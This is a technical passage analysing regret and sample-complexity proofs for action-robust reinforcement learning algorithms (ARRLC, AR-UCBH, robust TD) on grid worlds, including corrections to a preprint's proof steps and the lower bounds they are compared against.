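The next step proves the ordering on which the certificates rest: upper value, best robust value, robust value of the current policy, lower value, from highest to lowest. The middle inequality is true by definition. For the outer two, the proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where all four values are zero. Suppose that the ordering holds at step h + 1. Before the cap at H − h + 1, which V* can't exceed anyway, the upper estimate of an action differs from its true robust Q-value by

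$$(\hat r-R)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\big[\overline V_{h+1}(s')-V^*_{h+1}(s')\big]+\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s')-P(s')\big]V^*_{h+1}(s')+\theta .$$

The sum with $\overline V_{h+1}-V^*_{h+1}$ can't be negative, by the assumption about step h + 1. The reward error and the transition error can be negative, but the bonus θ is large enough to cancel both, so the upper estimate is at least Q*. The same calculation with the signs reversed puts the lower estimate below the robust Q-value of the current policy, but the preprint's proof of this step has a gap because the policy depends on the data.

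The proof must still go from action values to state values, and the adversary makes this step harder than in ordinary proofs. The lower estimate of a state's value should account for the worst replacement action, but the learner doesn't know which action that is. Its planned adversary picks the action with the smallest lower estimate, which may not be the worst one.

Suppose that "left" has a robust Q-value of 0.6 and "down" has 1.0, so "left" is the worst replacement. The learner has tried "left" often and gives it a lower estimate of 0.5. It has hardly tried "down", whose lower estimate is 0.2. The planned adversary therefore picks "down". This mistake can't make the lower value too high, because 0.2 is the smallest lower estimate in the state, and the lower estimate of the worst action is already below that action's true value. In symbols, with b* for the true worst replacement,

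$$\min_b\underline Q_h(s,b)\ \le\ \underline Q_h(s,b^*)\ \le\ Q_h^{\overline\pi}(s,b^*)=\min_b Q_h^{\overline\pi}(s,b).$$

The upper value stays at or above V* whichever replacement the planned adversary picks, so a wrong choice only widens the certificate.

### Adding up the certificate widths

The ordering means that an episode's regret is at most the width of its certificate, so the proof only has to bound the sum of all widths. Write $G_h(s)=\overline V_h(s)-\underline V_h(s)$ for the gap between the two estimates in a state. ARRLC computes both estimates with the same two actions, the same weights and the same average rewards. The rewards cancel in the difference, which leaves

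$$G_h(s_h)\le\sum_a\tilde\pi_h(a\mid s_h)\Big[\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s_h,a)\,G_{h+1}(s')+2\,\theta_h(s_h,a)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour policy. The gap now is thus at most the average gap one step later plus twice the average bonus.

An episode doesn't visit averages, however. It executes one action and reaches one next state. The proof therefore replaces the averages by what actually happened and keeps account of the differences:

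| Source of the difference | Bound on the sum over all K episodes |
|---|---|
| Which player's action the learner executed, with estimated transitions | $H\sqrt{2HK\iota}$ |
| Which player's action the learner executed, with true transitions and a factor of 1/H | $\sqrt{2HK\iota}$ |
| Which next state followed | $H\sqrt{2HK\iota}$ |
| Bonuses and errors in the transition estimates | order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}\,\iota+S^2AH^3\iota^2$ |

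The first three rows are random fluctuations. The difference at each step has mean zero given everything that happened before, because the learner fixes its estimates and policies before the episode starts. Over the HK steps of a run, most of these differences cancel. Each is at most H in size, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum by $H\sqrt{2HK\iota}$ with high probability. Without cancellation, the sum could reach H²K.

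The first two sums come from simulating failures at random. If ρ = 0, the learner always executes the agent's action and both sums vanish. They add little to the regret bound because they grow like √(H³K), without the factor √(SA), which is about 14 on the grid.

The fourth row contains all the terms that grow with the number of states. Part of it comes from replacing the estimated transition probabilities by the true ones when averaging $G_{h+1}$. These gaps are computed from the data, so Bernstein's inequality for a fixed function doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues therefore bound the error of each next state's probability separately and add the S errors. The resulting error per visit is at most 1/H of the average gap plus SH²ι/N. The sum of 1/N over all visits is at most about SAHι, so the second part adds up to S²AH³ι². This state-by-state bound is the main source of the large second term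 in the theorem.

Small shares of the gap, such as this 1/H, compound over the episode. In the preprint, each step multiplies the gap by at most (1 + 1/H)³, which compounds to less than 21 over H steps. The preprint seems to count the width term of the bonus only once here, although it enters both the upper and the lower estimate and so contributes twice. Counting it twice raises the factor per step to (1 + 1/H)⁴ and the constant to 55, but doesn't change the rate.

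### Why variance saves a factor of √H

The leading term of the theorem comes from the part of the bonus that shrinks as 1/√N. Consider first what a simpler bonus of the size $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$ would give. Each time the learner executes an action in a given state at a given step, its count N rises by one. The contributions of that action are then proportional to 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and n of them add up to at most 2√n. At each step the SA counts together equal K, and the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2√(SAK). Over H steps, with the factor H from the bonus, the regret is of order

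$$H\cdot H\sqrt{SAK\,\iota}=\sqrt{SAH^4K\,\iota}.$$

This is √H times the bound in the theorem, ignoring logarithms. With 100 steps per episode, the regret bound is ten times larger, and reaching the same ε takes a hundred times as many episodes, because the number of episodes grows with the square of this factor.

The simpler bonus is calculated as if the next state could change the total reward by H at every step, which can't be true of all the steps in one episode. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. For a fixed policy, the variances of the next state's value at each step add up, on average, to no more than this. For example, if a coin toss at the first step decides whether the agent earns H or nothing, the variance is H²/4 at that step and zero at every later step. If each step instead has its own coin toss for a reward of 1, the variance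 is 1/4 at each step and H/4 in total.

The proof uses this fact through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other:

$$\sum\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\iota}{N}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum\sigma^2}\cdot\sqrt{\sum\frac{\iota}{N}} .$$

Both sums cover all HK steps. The first is of order H²K because the total variance in each episode is limited; it would be H³K if every variance were H². The second is of order SAHι². The square root of their product is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}\,\iota$, the leading term of the theorem.

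#### Two players and one executed action

In most earlier proofs of this type, the learner follows a deterministic policy, so each step involves the variance of one action. In ARRLC, the gap of a state contains the bonuses of both players' actions, whichever one the learner executes. For example, when a robot at a ledge moves right as intended, the uncertainty about "down" still counts in that state's certificate, with weight ρ. Liu and colleagues name this dependence on both actions as one of the two main difficulties in their analysis. The other is that the planned adversary may not be the true worst one.

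What the proof has to bound is therefore the weighted sum

$$(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2(s,\overline\pi)+\rho\,\sigma^2(s,\underline\pi),$$

where σ²(s,a) is the variance of the next state's value after action a. An observer who doesn't know in advance which player will act sees a larger variance, since the choice of player is a further source of uncertainty. Suppose that "right" always leads to a state with value 10, "down" leads to a state with value 0 or 8 with equal probability, and ρ = 0.1. The variances of the two actions are 0 and 16, so the weighted sum is 1.6. The observer sees the value 10 with probability 0.9 and the values 0 and 8 with probability 0.05 each, which gives a variance of 4.84. The extra 3.24 comes from the difference between the average outcomes of the two actions.

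The observer's variance, unlike the weighted sum, adds up correctly over an episode because the learner draws the action at random. The weighted sum is never larger than this variance, so any upper bound on the variance also bounds the sum.

#### The limit itself

To carry out this addition, Liu and colleagues replace the midpoint of the upper and lower estimates, which ARRLC uses in the bonus, with C, the value the agent would earn with its best response to the planned adversary. The midpoint doesn't work here because it isn't the value of any policy. C lies between the two estimates, so the replacement adds only an amount that depends on the gap and terms that shrink as N grows.

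This choice has a convenient property. The best response earns at least as much as the agent's current policy, and rewards are never negative. When the learner executes its current pair of policies for one step, the expected value of C at the next state, $\mathbb E\,C_{h+1}$, is therefore no higher than $C_h(s_h)$. Over an episode C falls, on average, from at most H to 0. The variance at step h is the expected square of $C_{h+1}$ minus the square of its expectation. Leaving aside random fluctuations, and shifting the index of the squares by one step, gives

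$$\sum_{h}\sigma_h^2\ \le\ \sum_{h}\Big[C_h(s_h)^2-(\mathbb E\,C_{h+1})^2\Big]\ \le\ 2H\sum_{h}\Big[C_h(s_h)-\mathbb E\,C_{h+1}\Big]\ \le\ 2H^2 .$$

The middle inequality holds because a difference of squares is the difference times the sum, and the sum of two values is at most 2H. The final inequality holds because the decreases in C sum to at most H. With the fluctuations included, the bound for K episodes is 3H²K + 9H³ι/2.

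The preprint does not fully support its claim that C lies below the upper estimate. Liu and colleagues say that this follows in the same way as the ordering above, but the inequalities they list cover only V* and the robust value of the current policy, while C depends on the planned adversary, which the learner computed from the data. The fix for the gap in the proof of the lower estimate also works here and again adds regret of order S²AH³.

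### Counting visits to an action that is not taken

The sum of 1/N requires the same care as the variances. If the learner executes an action at every visit to a state, the action's count there rises by one each time, so each fraction 1/n appears once in the sum. The preprint regroups the visits this way for both the agent's action and the adversary's action, as if the learner executed both at every visit.

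The learner executes only one of the two players' actions on each visit. If the players always pick the same two actions in a state and ρ = 0.1, then after 1,000 visits the learner has executed the adversary's action about 100 times, so that action's count stays at each value for about ten visits. Each fraction from 1/1 to 1/100 therefore appears about ten times in the sum, which comes to about 52. The preprint's regrouping counts each fraction once and gives 5.2. In general, the preprint's sum is too small by a factor of about 1/ρ for the adversary's action and about 1/(1 − ρ) for the agent's action.

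The theorem survives, because the gap of a state contains the adversary's bonus only with weight ρ. In the example 0.1 × 52 = 5.2, the figure that the regrouping gave. The preprint loses this advantage by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each player separately and bringing in the weights afterwards. A repair, which is not in the preprint, is to keep the weights inside both factors from the start:

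$$\sum_{k,h}\sum_a\tilde\pi(a)\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2(a)\,\iota}{N(a)}}\ \le\ \Big(\sum_{k,h}\sum_a\tilde\pi(a)\,\sigma^2(a)\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_{k,h}\sum_a\tilde\pi(a)\,\frac{\iota}{N(a)}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\tilde\pi(a)$, σ²(a) and N(a) are the values in the state that the learner visits at step h of episode k. The first factor contains the weighted variances bounded by the previous argument. In the second factor, the inner sum is the average of ι/N over the two players' actions, weighted by each action's probability of being executed. Summed over steps and episodes, this average therefore equals, up to random fluctuation, the sum of ι/N over the actions that the learner executed, for which the regrouping is correct.

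The proof also needs an inequality that bounds the sum of the conditional averages of 1/N by the sum of its observed values. Because 1/N always lies between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ the first sum is at most 1.6 times the second sum, plus 1.6 log(1/δ). The Azuma–Hoeffding bound would be too loose here, since it allows a deviation of order √(HK) in a sum that should grow only with log K. The observed values add up to at most SAH(2 + log K), because each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step contributes at most 2 + log K. The second factor is then of the order the preprint claims, and the leading term remains $\sqrt{SAH^3K}\,\iota$. The other sums over visits, those of 1/√N and of 1/N alone, can be repaired in the same way.

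The repaired step also explains why ρ is absent from the theorem. A small ρ makes data about the adversary's actions scarce, but it reduces their influence on the certificate by the same factor. This balance requires the learner to inject failures at the rate it plans for. If it planned for ρ = 0.1 but injected failures with probability 0.01, the count of the adversary's action would grow a tenth as fast while its weight stayed the same. The adversary's part of the sum in the second factor would then be about ten times larger, and its share of the leading term could grow by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.2.

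### From regret to a number of episodes

The policy that ARRLC returns falls short of the best by at most the average certificate width. The proof bounds the sum of the widths as well as the regret, so dividing that bound by K gives, for some constant c,

$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^{\mathrm{out}}}(s_1)\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K G_1^k(s_1)\ \le\ c\left(\sqrt{\frac{SAH^3}{K}}\;\iota+\frac{S^2AH^3\iota^2}{K}\right).$$

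The right-hand side is at most ε if each of its two terms is at most ε/2. The first term requires K to be at least 4c²SAH³ι²/ε², and the second requires K to be at least 2cS²AH³ι²/ε. Adding these two bounds gives the sample complexity in the theorem.

For a small enough ε the term with 1/ε² is the larger one, and the sample complexity is then of order SAH³ι²/ε². The preprint says that this happens for ε ≤ H/S. Its own bound gives a different threshold:

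$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \ge\ \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac1\varepsilon\ \ge\ S\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ \le\ \frac1S .$$

The threshold H/S would be right if the second term were smaller by a factor of H. On the grid, where the maximum total reward is 100, H/S is about 2.1 and 1/S is about 0.021. The table shows the two terms for three tolerances, omitting constants and logarithms.

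| ε | SAH³/ε² | S²AH³/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 million | 1.8 billion |
| 2 | 48 million | 4.6 billion |
| 1/48 | 440 billion | 440 billion |

A tolerance of ε = 2 is within the preprint's threshold, yet the second term is 96 times the first. At the tolerances anyone is likely to ask for on this grid, the guaranteed number of episodes therefore grows with the square of the number of states. It also grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε², so halving the tolerance only doubles it. The proof gives an upper bound, and ARRLC may need far fewer episodes because the second term comes largely from conservative steps in the analysis.

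The regret bound has a matching threshold, since its leading term is the larger one when $\sqrt{SAH^3K}\,\iota\ge S^2AH^3\iota^2$, or K ≥ S³AH³ι². (The preprint prints ι instead of ι².) On the grid, this is again about 440 billion episodes without the logarithms, and about 10¹⁵ with them for δ = 0.05. The rate that Liu and colleagues call minimax optimal is the leading term alone, so the claim applies to runs at least this long or to a tolerance of at most 1/S.

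## Robust temporal-difference learning and its optimistic variant

The robust TD methods that Klima and colleagues published in 2019 keep a single table of Q-values, like ordinary Q-learning, and change only the target of the update. Unlike ARRLC, they don't estimate every transition probability or make a new plan after each episode. They are therefore simple and use little memory and computation, but nobody has bounded the number of episodes they need. AR-UCBH (Action Robust Q-learning with UCB-Hoeffding), the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, adds bonuses and a second table to the same kind of update, which makes such a bound possible.

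### An update that allows for failures

The target in Q-learning is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Klima and colleagues suppose instead that an adversary takes control in s′ with probability ρ. Their method Q(κ) uses the target

$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\max_a Q(s',a)+\rho\min_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

They change a second method, Expected SARSA, in the same way. Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will stop exploring and always take its best action. Expected SARSA averages over the actions of the policy π that the agent really follows, including its exploratory moves. The robust version has the target

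$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,Q(s',a)+\rho\min_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

Suppose the entry to be updated is 2.0, the reward is 0.5, and the next state has three actions with Q-values of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. The agent explores by taking a uniformly random action with probability ε = 0.1.

| Method | Value of the next state | Target | New entry |
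|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 3.00 | 3.200 | 2.120 |
| Expected SARSA | 2.90 | 3.110 | 2.111 |
| Q(κ) | 2.80 | 3.020 | 2.102 |
| Robust Expected SARSA | 2.71 | 2.939 | 2.094 |

The learner computes the adversary's term from its own table, so no failures need to occur during training. One table is enough for both players because the adversary chooses among the agent's own actions. Klima and colleagues point out that the state could instead include who is in control, but this would double the number of states, and the agent could learn about failures only by experiencing them.

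Their general rule allows any number of controllers, each with its own policy and a probability of taking over that can depend on the state. It could model a robot whose wheels slip only on wet floors. If replacement actions are chosen uniformly at random, the minimum becomes an average, and the next state in the example is worth 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 2.9. Ordinary Expected SARSA gives the same value because random exploration and random failure have the same effect on the next action.

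Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning (2003) already mixed the highest and lowest Q-values. *SQT* (Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a different learning method, gives the formula for β-pessimistic Q-learning, which is the target of Q(κ) with β in place of ρ. *SQT* also identifies the extreme case β = 1 with Heger's minimax Q-learning (1994). The basic update is therefore Gaskett's. Klima and colleagues add the general rule for several controllers, the versions for Expected SARSA and for several agents, and proofs of convergence.

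*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mixture for a purpose unrelated to failures, which is to correct the upward bias from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 2, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.5 with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 2.25 on average and the smaller one 1.75. At ρ = 0.1, the robust target reduces the average error from 0.25 to 0.20. A robust method can therefore beat Q-learning in a noisy problem partly because it reduces this bias, which is unrelated to robustness.

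### The equation that the table solves

The entries of Q(κ) stop changing on average when each equals the average of its target over the possible rewards and next states. This condition is the discounted robust Bellman optimality equation that Tessler and colleagues derived from their game. As in the episodic model, Q(s,a) accounts only for failures after the action a. The risk of a failure at the first step is included when the designer combines the Q-values of the starting state with the weights 1 − ρ and ρ.

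Robust TD differs from the model of Liu and colleagues in its horizon. It discounts later rewards and uses the same table at every step, so it can't represent a policy that takes more risks as an episode nears its end. To learn the episodic values, one would set γ = 1 and keep a separate table for each step, which would raise the number of entries on the 48-cell grid from 192 to 19,200.

Robust Expected SARSA solves a slightly different equation if ε stays fixed, because it accounts for the agent's future exploratory moves as well as the adversary's. In the example it values the next state at 2.71 instead of 2.80. The theorem of Klima and colleagues uses one symbol for both limits, but the two are equal only when ε shrinks to zero. If exploration will be turned off after training, robust Expected SARSA with a fixed ε therefore gives values that are too low and possibly a policy that is too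 cautious.

### Conditions for convergence

For a fixed ρ, both methods converge to their limits with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, and the learning rates for every state and action satisfy

$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty .$$

The first sum can be infinite only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The second condition makes the learning rates shrink fast enough for random errors to average out. A rate of 1/t on the t-th visit meets both conditions.

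The proof applies a general result by Szepesvári and Littman, which requires that mixing the maximum and the minimum never increases the largest difference between two tables. Discounting then shrinks this difference, as it does in value iteration.

By another theorem, both methods converge to the ordinary optimal Q-values if the assumed ρ shrinks to zero during learning. For Expected SARSA, exploration must also fade out, but slowly enough that the agent tries every action infinitely often. Klima and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that robust Expected SARSA converges when ρ stays fixed and exploration fades.

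These theorems don't give a rate of convergence, and convergence can be very slow. Consider a single state with a single action, a constant reward of 0 and γ = 0.99. The correct Q-value is 0, and the estimate starts at 1. With a learning rate of 1/t, the t-th update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.01/t, so the estimate takes roughly 10³⁰ updates to fall to one half. A constant learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to 693 updates, but it violates the second condition, and in a noisy problem the estimates would keep fluctuating. The learning rate used by Jin and colleagues, (H + 1)/(H + t), meets both conditions on the sums and takes about 100 updates for H = 100.

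The theorems also don't give a rule for exploring. They assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, which it does if it occasionally acts at random. This holds even in the combination lock described by Jin and colleagues, but such a learner can need about a million episodes there to find its first reward. At any finite time, the table of value estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true values, so a designer who stops training can't tell from it how good the current policy is.

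### Tests on two grids

Klima and colleagues tested their methods on two grid worlds against Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. SARSA is noisier than Expected SARSA because its updates use only the next action the agent takes. The paper reports returns only as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify. The experiments also set γ = 1, which the paper's convergence proof does not cover.

In Cliff Walking, a single agent crosses a grid from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Klima and colleagues ran three versions: one in which every chosen action took effect, one with a random action 10% of the time, and one in which an attacker took over 10% of the time and chose the action with the lowest Q-value. All learners explored with ε = 0.1, and the robust ones assumed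 ρ = 0.1.

Over the first 100 episodes, averaged across 300 trials, the robust methods did better than all three baselines, most clearly under attack. Over 100,000 episodes and 10 trials, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

All these returns come from training, during which the agent still explores. Even without failures, the agent therefore makes random moves next to the cliff, which favours a cautious policy. This probably explains much of the result. With four actions and a known best action, the worst action in the next state has a weight of 0 in Q-learning, 0.1/4 = 0.025 in Expected SARSA, 0.1 in Q(κ) and 0.1225 in robust Expected SARSA. After one fall, the robust methods pass more of the loss on to neighbouring cells, so the agent learns sooner to keep its distance.

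Klima and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 episodes without failures, then ran 50,000 trials with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. The assumed ρ matched the true value each time. The robust methods did well in Cliff Walking, but in some cases only about as well as SARSA or Expected SARSA. They attribute the similar performance to the small number of safe routes.

A calculation for the standard grid of 4 rows and 12 columns supports them. The shortest route takes 13 moves and passes ten cells from which one wrong move leads off the cliff. A route one row further away takes 15 moves. Each fall reduces the return by a little over 100, so the longer route has the higher expected return once the chance of falling exceeds about 0.002 at each of the ten cells. Expected SARSA accounts for its own exploratory moves, which give a 0.025 chance of falling at each cell, so it also moves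 away from the edge without any model of an attack.

#### Two agents and one robot

Puddle World has more routes. Two agents jointly steer one robot from the top left corner of a grid to the bottom right. One agent can move it up, down or not at all, and the other can move it left, right, two cells right or not at all. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and each puddle a penalty of 100, as before. The agents share a table of Q-values for the 12 pairs of actions and communicate freely during learning.

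An attack hits at most one agent at a time, and each agent is equally likely to be the target. The robust Q-learning target values the next state at

$$(1-\rho)\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}Q(s',a_1,a_2)+\frac{\rho}{2}\min_{a_1}\max_{a_2}Q(s',a_1,a_2)+\frac{\rho}{2}\min_{a_2}\max_{a_1}Q(s',a_1,a_2),$$

and Klima and colleagues prove that this version converges too.

They describe the attacker as moving last, but the order of the minimum and maximum implies the opposite. In the second term, the attacker sets $a_1$ first and the healthy agent then picks the best reply. Suppose the robot is safe (Q-value 2) if both agents move or both stay, but ends up in a puddle (Q-value 0) if only one moves. Under the formula, the next state is worth 2 at any ρ, because the healthy agent always matches the attacked one. If the attacker moved last, the state would be worth 1.8 at ρ = 0.1. The formula is therefore too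 optimistic for agents that can't see an attack in time to respond.

In Puddle World, Q(κ) did better than the baselines at every attack probability. Even at ρ = 0.001, it found a path as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. This is consistent with the rewards, since a step next to a puddle then lowers the expected reward by about 0.1, which is less than the penalty for an extra move but enough to decide between routes of equal length.

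#### When the assumed probability is wrong

Klima and colleagues also trained the robust methods with ρ = 0.1 and tested them at attack probabilities above and below that value. The methods still beat all baselines in Puddle World and did about as well as SARSA in Cliff Walking, where SARSA's results varied widely between runs. Planning for failures can therefore help even when the designer somewhat misjudges their probability.

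The test covers errors in how often attacks are assumed to happen but not in what they are assumed to do, because the attacker still took the action with the lowest Q-value. That action also may not be the most harmful one when more attacks can follow, because Q-learning's values don't account for later failures.

### AR-UCBH: adding bonuses and a second table

Liu and colleagues return to the episodic model with H steps and no discounting. AR-UCBH keeps upper and lower estimates and picks both players' actions from them in the same way as ARRLC, but it updates them differently. After each step, it changes only the two entries for the action a it has just executed in state s:

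$$\overline Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\big[r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+b_t\big],$$

$$\underline Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\underline Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\big[r+\underline V_{h+1}(s')-b_t\big],$$

$$\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}} .$$

Here t is the number of times the learner has executed a in s at step h, and ι is a logarithmic factor much like the one in ARRLC. The algorithm then finds the action $\overline a$ with the highest upper estimate in s and the action $\underline a$ with the lowest lower estimate, and updates the value of the state:

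$$\overline V_h(s)\leftarrow\min\Big\{\overline V_h(s),\ (1-\rho)\,\overline Q_h(s,\overline a)+\rho\,\overline Q_h(s,\underline a)\Big\},$$

$$\underline V_h(s)\leftarrow\max\Big\{\underline V_h(s),\ (1-\rho)\,\underline Q_h(s,\overline a)+\rho\,\underline Q_h(s,\underline a)\Big\}.$$

Without the bonus, the two tables would estimate the same quantity, and the update would be the Q(κ) update with γ = 1 and a separate table for each step. The bonus makes one table an upper bound on the robust values and the other a lower bound, as in ARRLC.

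#### Why the algorithm sometimes withholds a new policy

Because of the minimum and maximum in the last two updates, upper values never rise and lower values never fall. This creates a problem for the lower value, which has to be valid for the policy that the algorithm outputs. Suppose a state's stored lower value is 2.5, computed when "right" had the highest upper estimate. Later "up" has the highest upper estimate, but the learner has hardly tried it, so the new lower value is only 1.7. The maximum keeps the stored value at 2.5. If the output policy now switched to "up", the certificate would still be 2.5, but the policy's actual value might be much lower.

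AR-UCBH therefore changes the output policy in a state only if the new lower value is at least as high as the stored one. In the example, it continues to output "right", but it executes "up" during training because it chooses its moves directly from the upper table. If "up" turns out to be good, its lower estimate rises and the output policy switches. The learner can thus explore risky actions without putting them into its output policy.

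ARRLC has no such rule because it recomputes all its values after each episode, so they are always the current policy's values. In AR-UCBH, the certificates can only get narrower, so the algorithm can return its last policy, whereas ARRLC has to store its best one.

The proof for the lower end of the certificate also avoids the gap in the preprint's proof for ARRLC. Every target uses the lower value stored before the learner observed the next state, so the standard inequality applies. Stored lower values never decrease, so old targets remain valid for later policies.

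#### The bound and its extra factor of H²

By Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues, the regret of AR-UCBH after K episodes is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^5K\,\iota}+SAH^2,$$

and the final policy is within ε of the best robust value once K is at least of order

$$\frac{SAH^5\iota}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof adds up the gaps between upper and lower values. The gap of a state is at most a weighted average of the gaps of the states that followed it on earlier visits, plus about twice the bonus, plus a random term that depends on which player's action the learner executed. Each gap reappears in later averages with a total weight of at most 1 + 1/H, which compounds to a factor of less than 3 over H steps. The bound includes only the bonus of the executed action, so the proof avoids the counting error in the preprint's argument for ARRLC.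 For each step, the bonuses add up to at most about $2\sqrt{H^3\iota}\cdot\sqrt{SAK}$, and summing over the H steps gives the leading term of the theorem.

The preprint assumes that each random term is at most H. But the algorithm doesn't cap its Q-values, so early in training the terms can be as large as a few times $\sqrt{H^3\iota}$. The correct bound on their sum is of order $H^2\sqrt K\,\iota$. This is still below the leading term if ι < SAH, which is 19,200 on the grid, so the theorem holds.

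The leading term of the regret is H times that of ARRLC, and the number of episodes grows with the square of this factor. Two separate causes each contribute a factor of H to the number of episodes:

- The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no use of the variance, as ARRLC's bonus does.
- The learning rate gives most of the weight to recent visits. For H = 100, the weighted average of 10,000 targets is about as precise as an equally weighted average of 200.

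Jin and colleagues refine the bonus using variance, which removes the first cause in ordinary Q-learning. Liu and colleagues do not extend this refinement to the action-robust problem.

AR-UCBH has one theoretical advantage. It never estimates transition probabilities, so its bound has no term that grows with S². This doesn't help on the 48-cell grid, where the bound for a tolerance of ε = 5, ignoring logarithms, is about 77 billion episodes for AR-UCBH and 1.8 billion for ARRLC. But ARRLC's second term, S²AH³/ε, exceeds AR-UCBH's leading term when S is larger than H²/ε. With 10,000 cells, AR-UCBH's bound is five times smaller than ARRLC's. ARRLC's S² term comes largely from a conservative proof, so this comparison of proven bounds may not reflect how the algorithms would perform.

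#### The bonus in practice

As with ARRLC, the constants are far too large for direct use. On the 48-cell grid with ι = 22.8, the first bonus is about 4,775, although an episode's return is at most 100. The learning rate on the first visit is 1, so the first update replaces the old entry. The action just tried then has an upper estimate above 4,775, while untried actions stay at 100 or less, so the agent keeps repeating the tried action. The adversary also keeps repeating an action it has tried, because that action's lower estimate is far below zero.

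This changes only when the bonus falls below 1, which takes at least 31 million episodes, compared with 2.3 million for ARRLC. In a shorter run, no lower value rises above zero, so the rule for withholding policies blocks every change and AR-UCBH returns the uniformly random policy it started with. Capping the Q-values, as ARRLC does, would stop the agent from preferring actions it has already tried, but would not reduce the number of episodes needed.

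The preprint contains no experiments with AR-UCBH, so it is unknown how well the algorithm would learn with a smaller bonus. Robust TD has no finite-time guarantee, but it did better than its baselines within 100 episodes in Cliff Walking.

### The three learning methods compared

The table compares Q(κ) with the two algorithms of Liu and colleagues. Figures in brackets are for the 48-cell grid, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

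| | Robust TD, Q(κ) | AR-UCBH | ARRLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | One Q-table (192 entries) | Upper and lower Q-tables, state values, visit counts and a policy (72,000 entries) | The same kinds of tables plus counts for every next state (about 920,000 more entries) |
| Computation per step | One entry, with a maximum and a minimum over A actions | Two entries, with a maximum and a minimum over A actions | Updates of the counts, plus replanning that averages about S²A operations per step (9,216) |
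| Failures in training | None needed | Injected with probability ρ | Injected with probability ρ |
| Assumes | Known ρ, γ < 1, shrinking learning rates, endless visits to every state and action | Known ρ, fixed H, a simulator in which the learner controls both players | Known ρ, fixed H, a simulator in which the learner controls both players |
| Exploration | Left to the designer | Built in, through the bonus | Built in, through the bonus |
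| Guarantee on regret | None | √(SAH⁵K) + SAH² | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ |
| Episodes to come within ε | No bound, only convergence in the limit | SAH⁵/ε² + SAH²/ε | SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε |
| Certificate | None | Yes, and it never widens | Yes, but it may widen, and the preprint's proof of the lower end has a gap |

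## Lower bounds and the sample cost of robustness

For small ε, ARRLC needs at most about SAH³/ε² episodes, but a faster algorithm could still exist. Ruling one out takes a lower bound, which is a number of episodes below which every algorithm fails on some problem. Liu and colleagues call ARRLC minimax optimal because the leading term of its upper bound matches the lower bound for ordinary learning, in which actions never fail.

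### The lower bound for ordinary learning

Jin and colleagues stated in 2018 that every algorithm has regret of order √(SAH³K) on some problem, but they only sketched the proof. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, gave a complete one. For K ≥ SAH, they show that the expected regret of any algorithm on some decision process is at least

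$$\frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\,\sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

They also consider algorithms that return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. On some process, such an algorithm needs on average at least

$$\frac{1}{3456}\cdot\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac1\delta$$

episodes, provided that ε ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16.

Both proofs use the same hard process. The agent starts in a waiting state, which it can leave at any of the first H/3 steps. It then walks down a tree to one of at least S/4 leaves and takes an action there. This action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step over at least the last third of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Each has probability ½, except that one combination of step, leaf and action, unknown to the agent, raises the probability of the good state to ½ + ε′. Rewards begin only after the last possible departure,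 so waiting loses no reward and reveals nothing about when to leave.

A learner can find the combination only by testing all of them, and each episode tests one. For a tolerance of ε = 1 on a problem the size of the 48-cell grid (S = 48, A = 4, H = 100), the proof sets ε′ to about 0.03. The tree has about 34 leaves, which gives about 4,500 combinations. By the inequalities in the proof, telling a 53% chance from an even one takes on average at least about 370 tests of each at δ = 0.05, or about 1.7 million episodes in total. The general formula above guarantees only 166,000, because it rests on cruder bounds for the number of leaves and the depth of the tree. (The 48 states don't form a complete tree, so these figures are approximate.)

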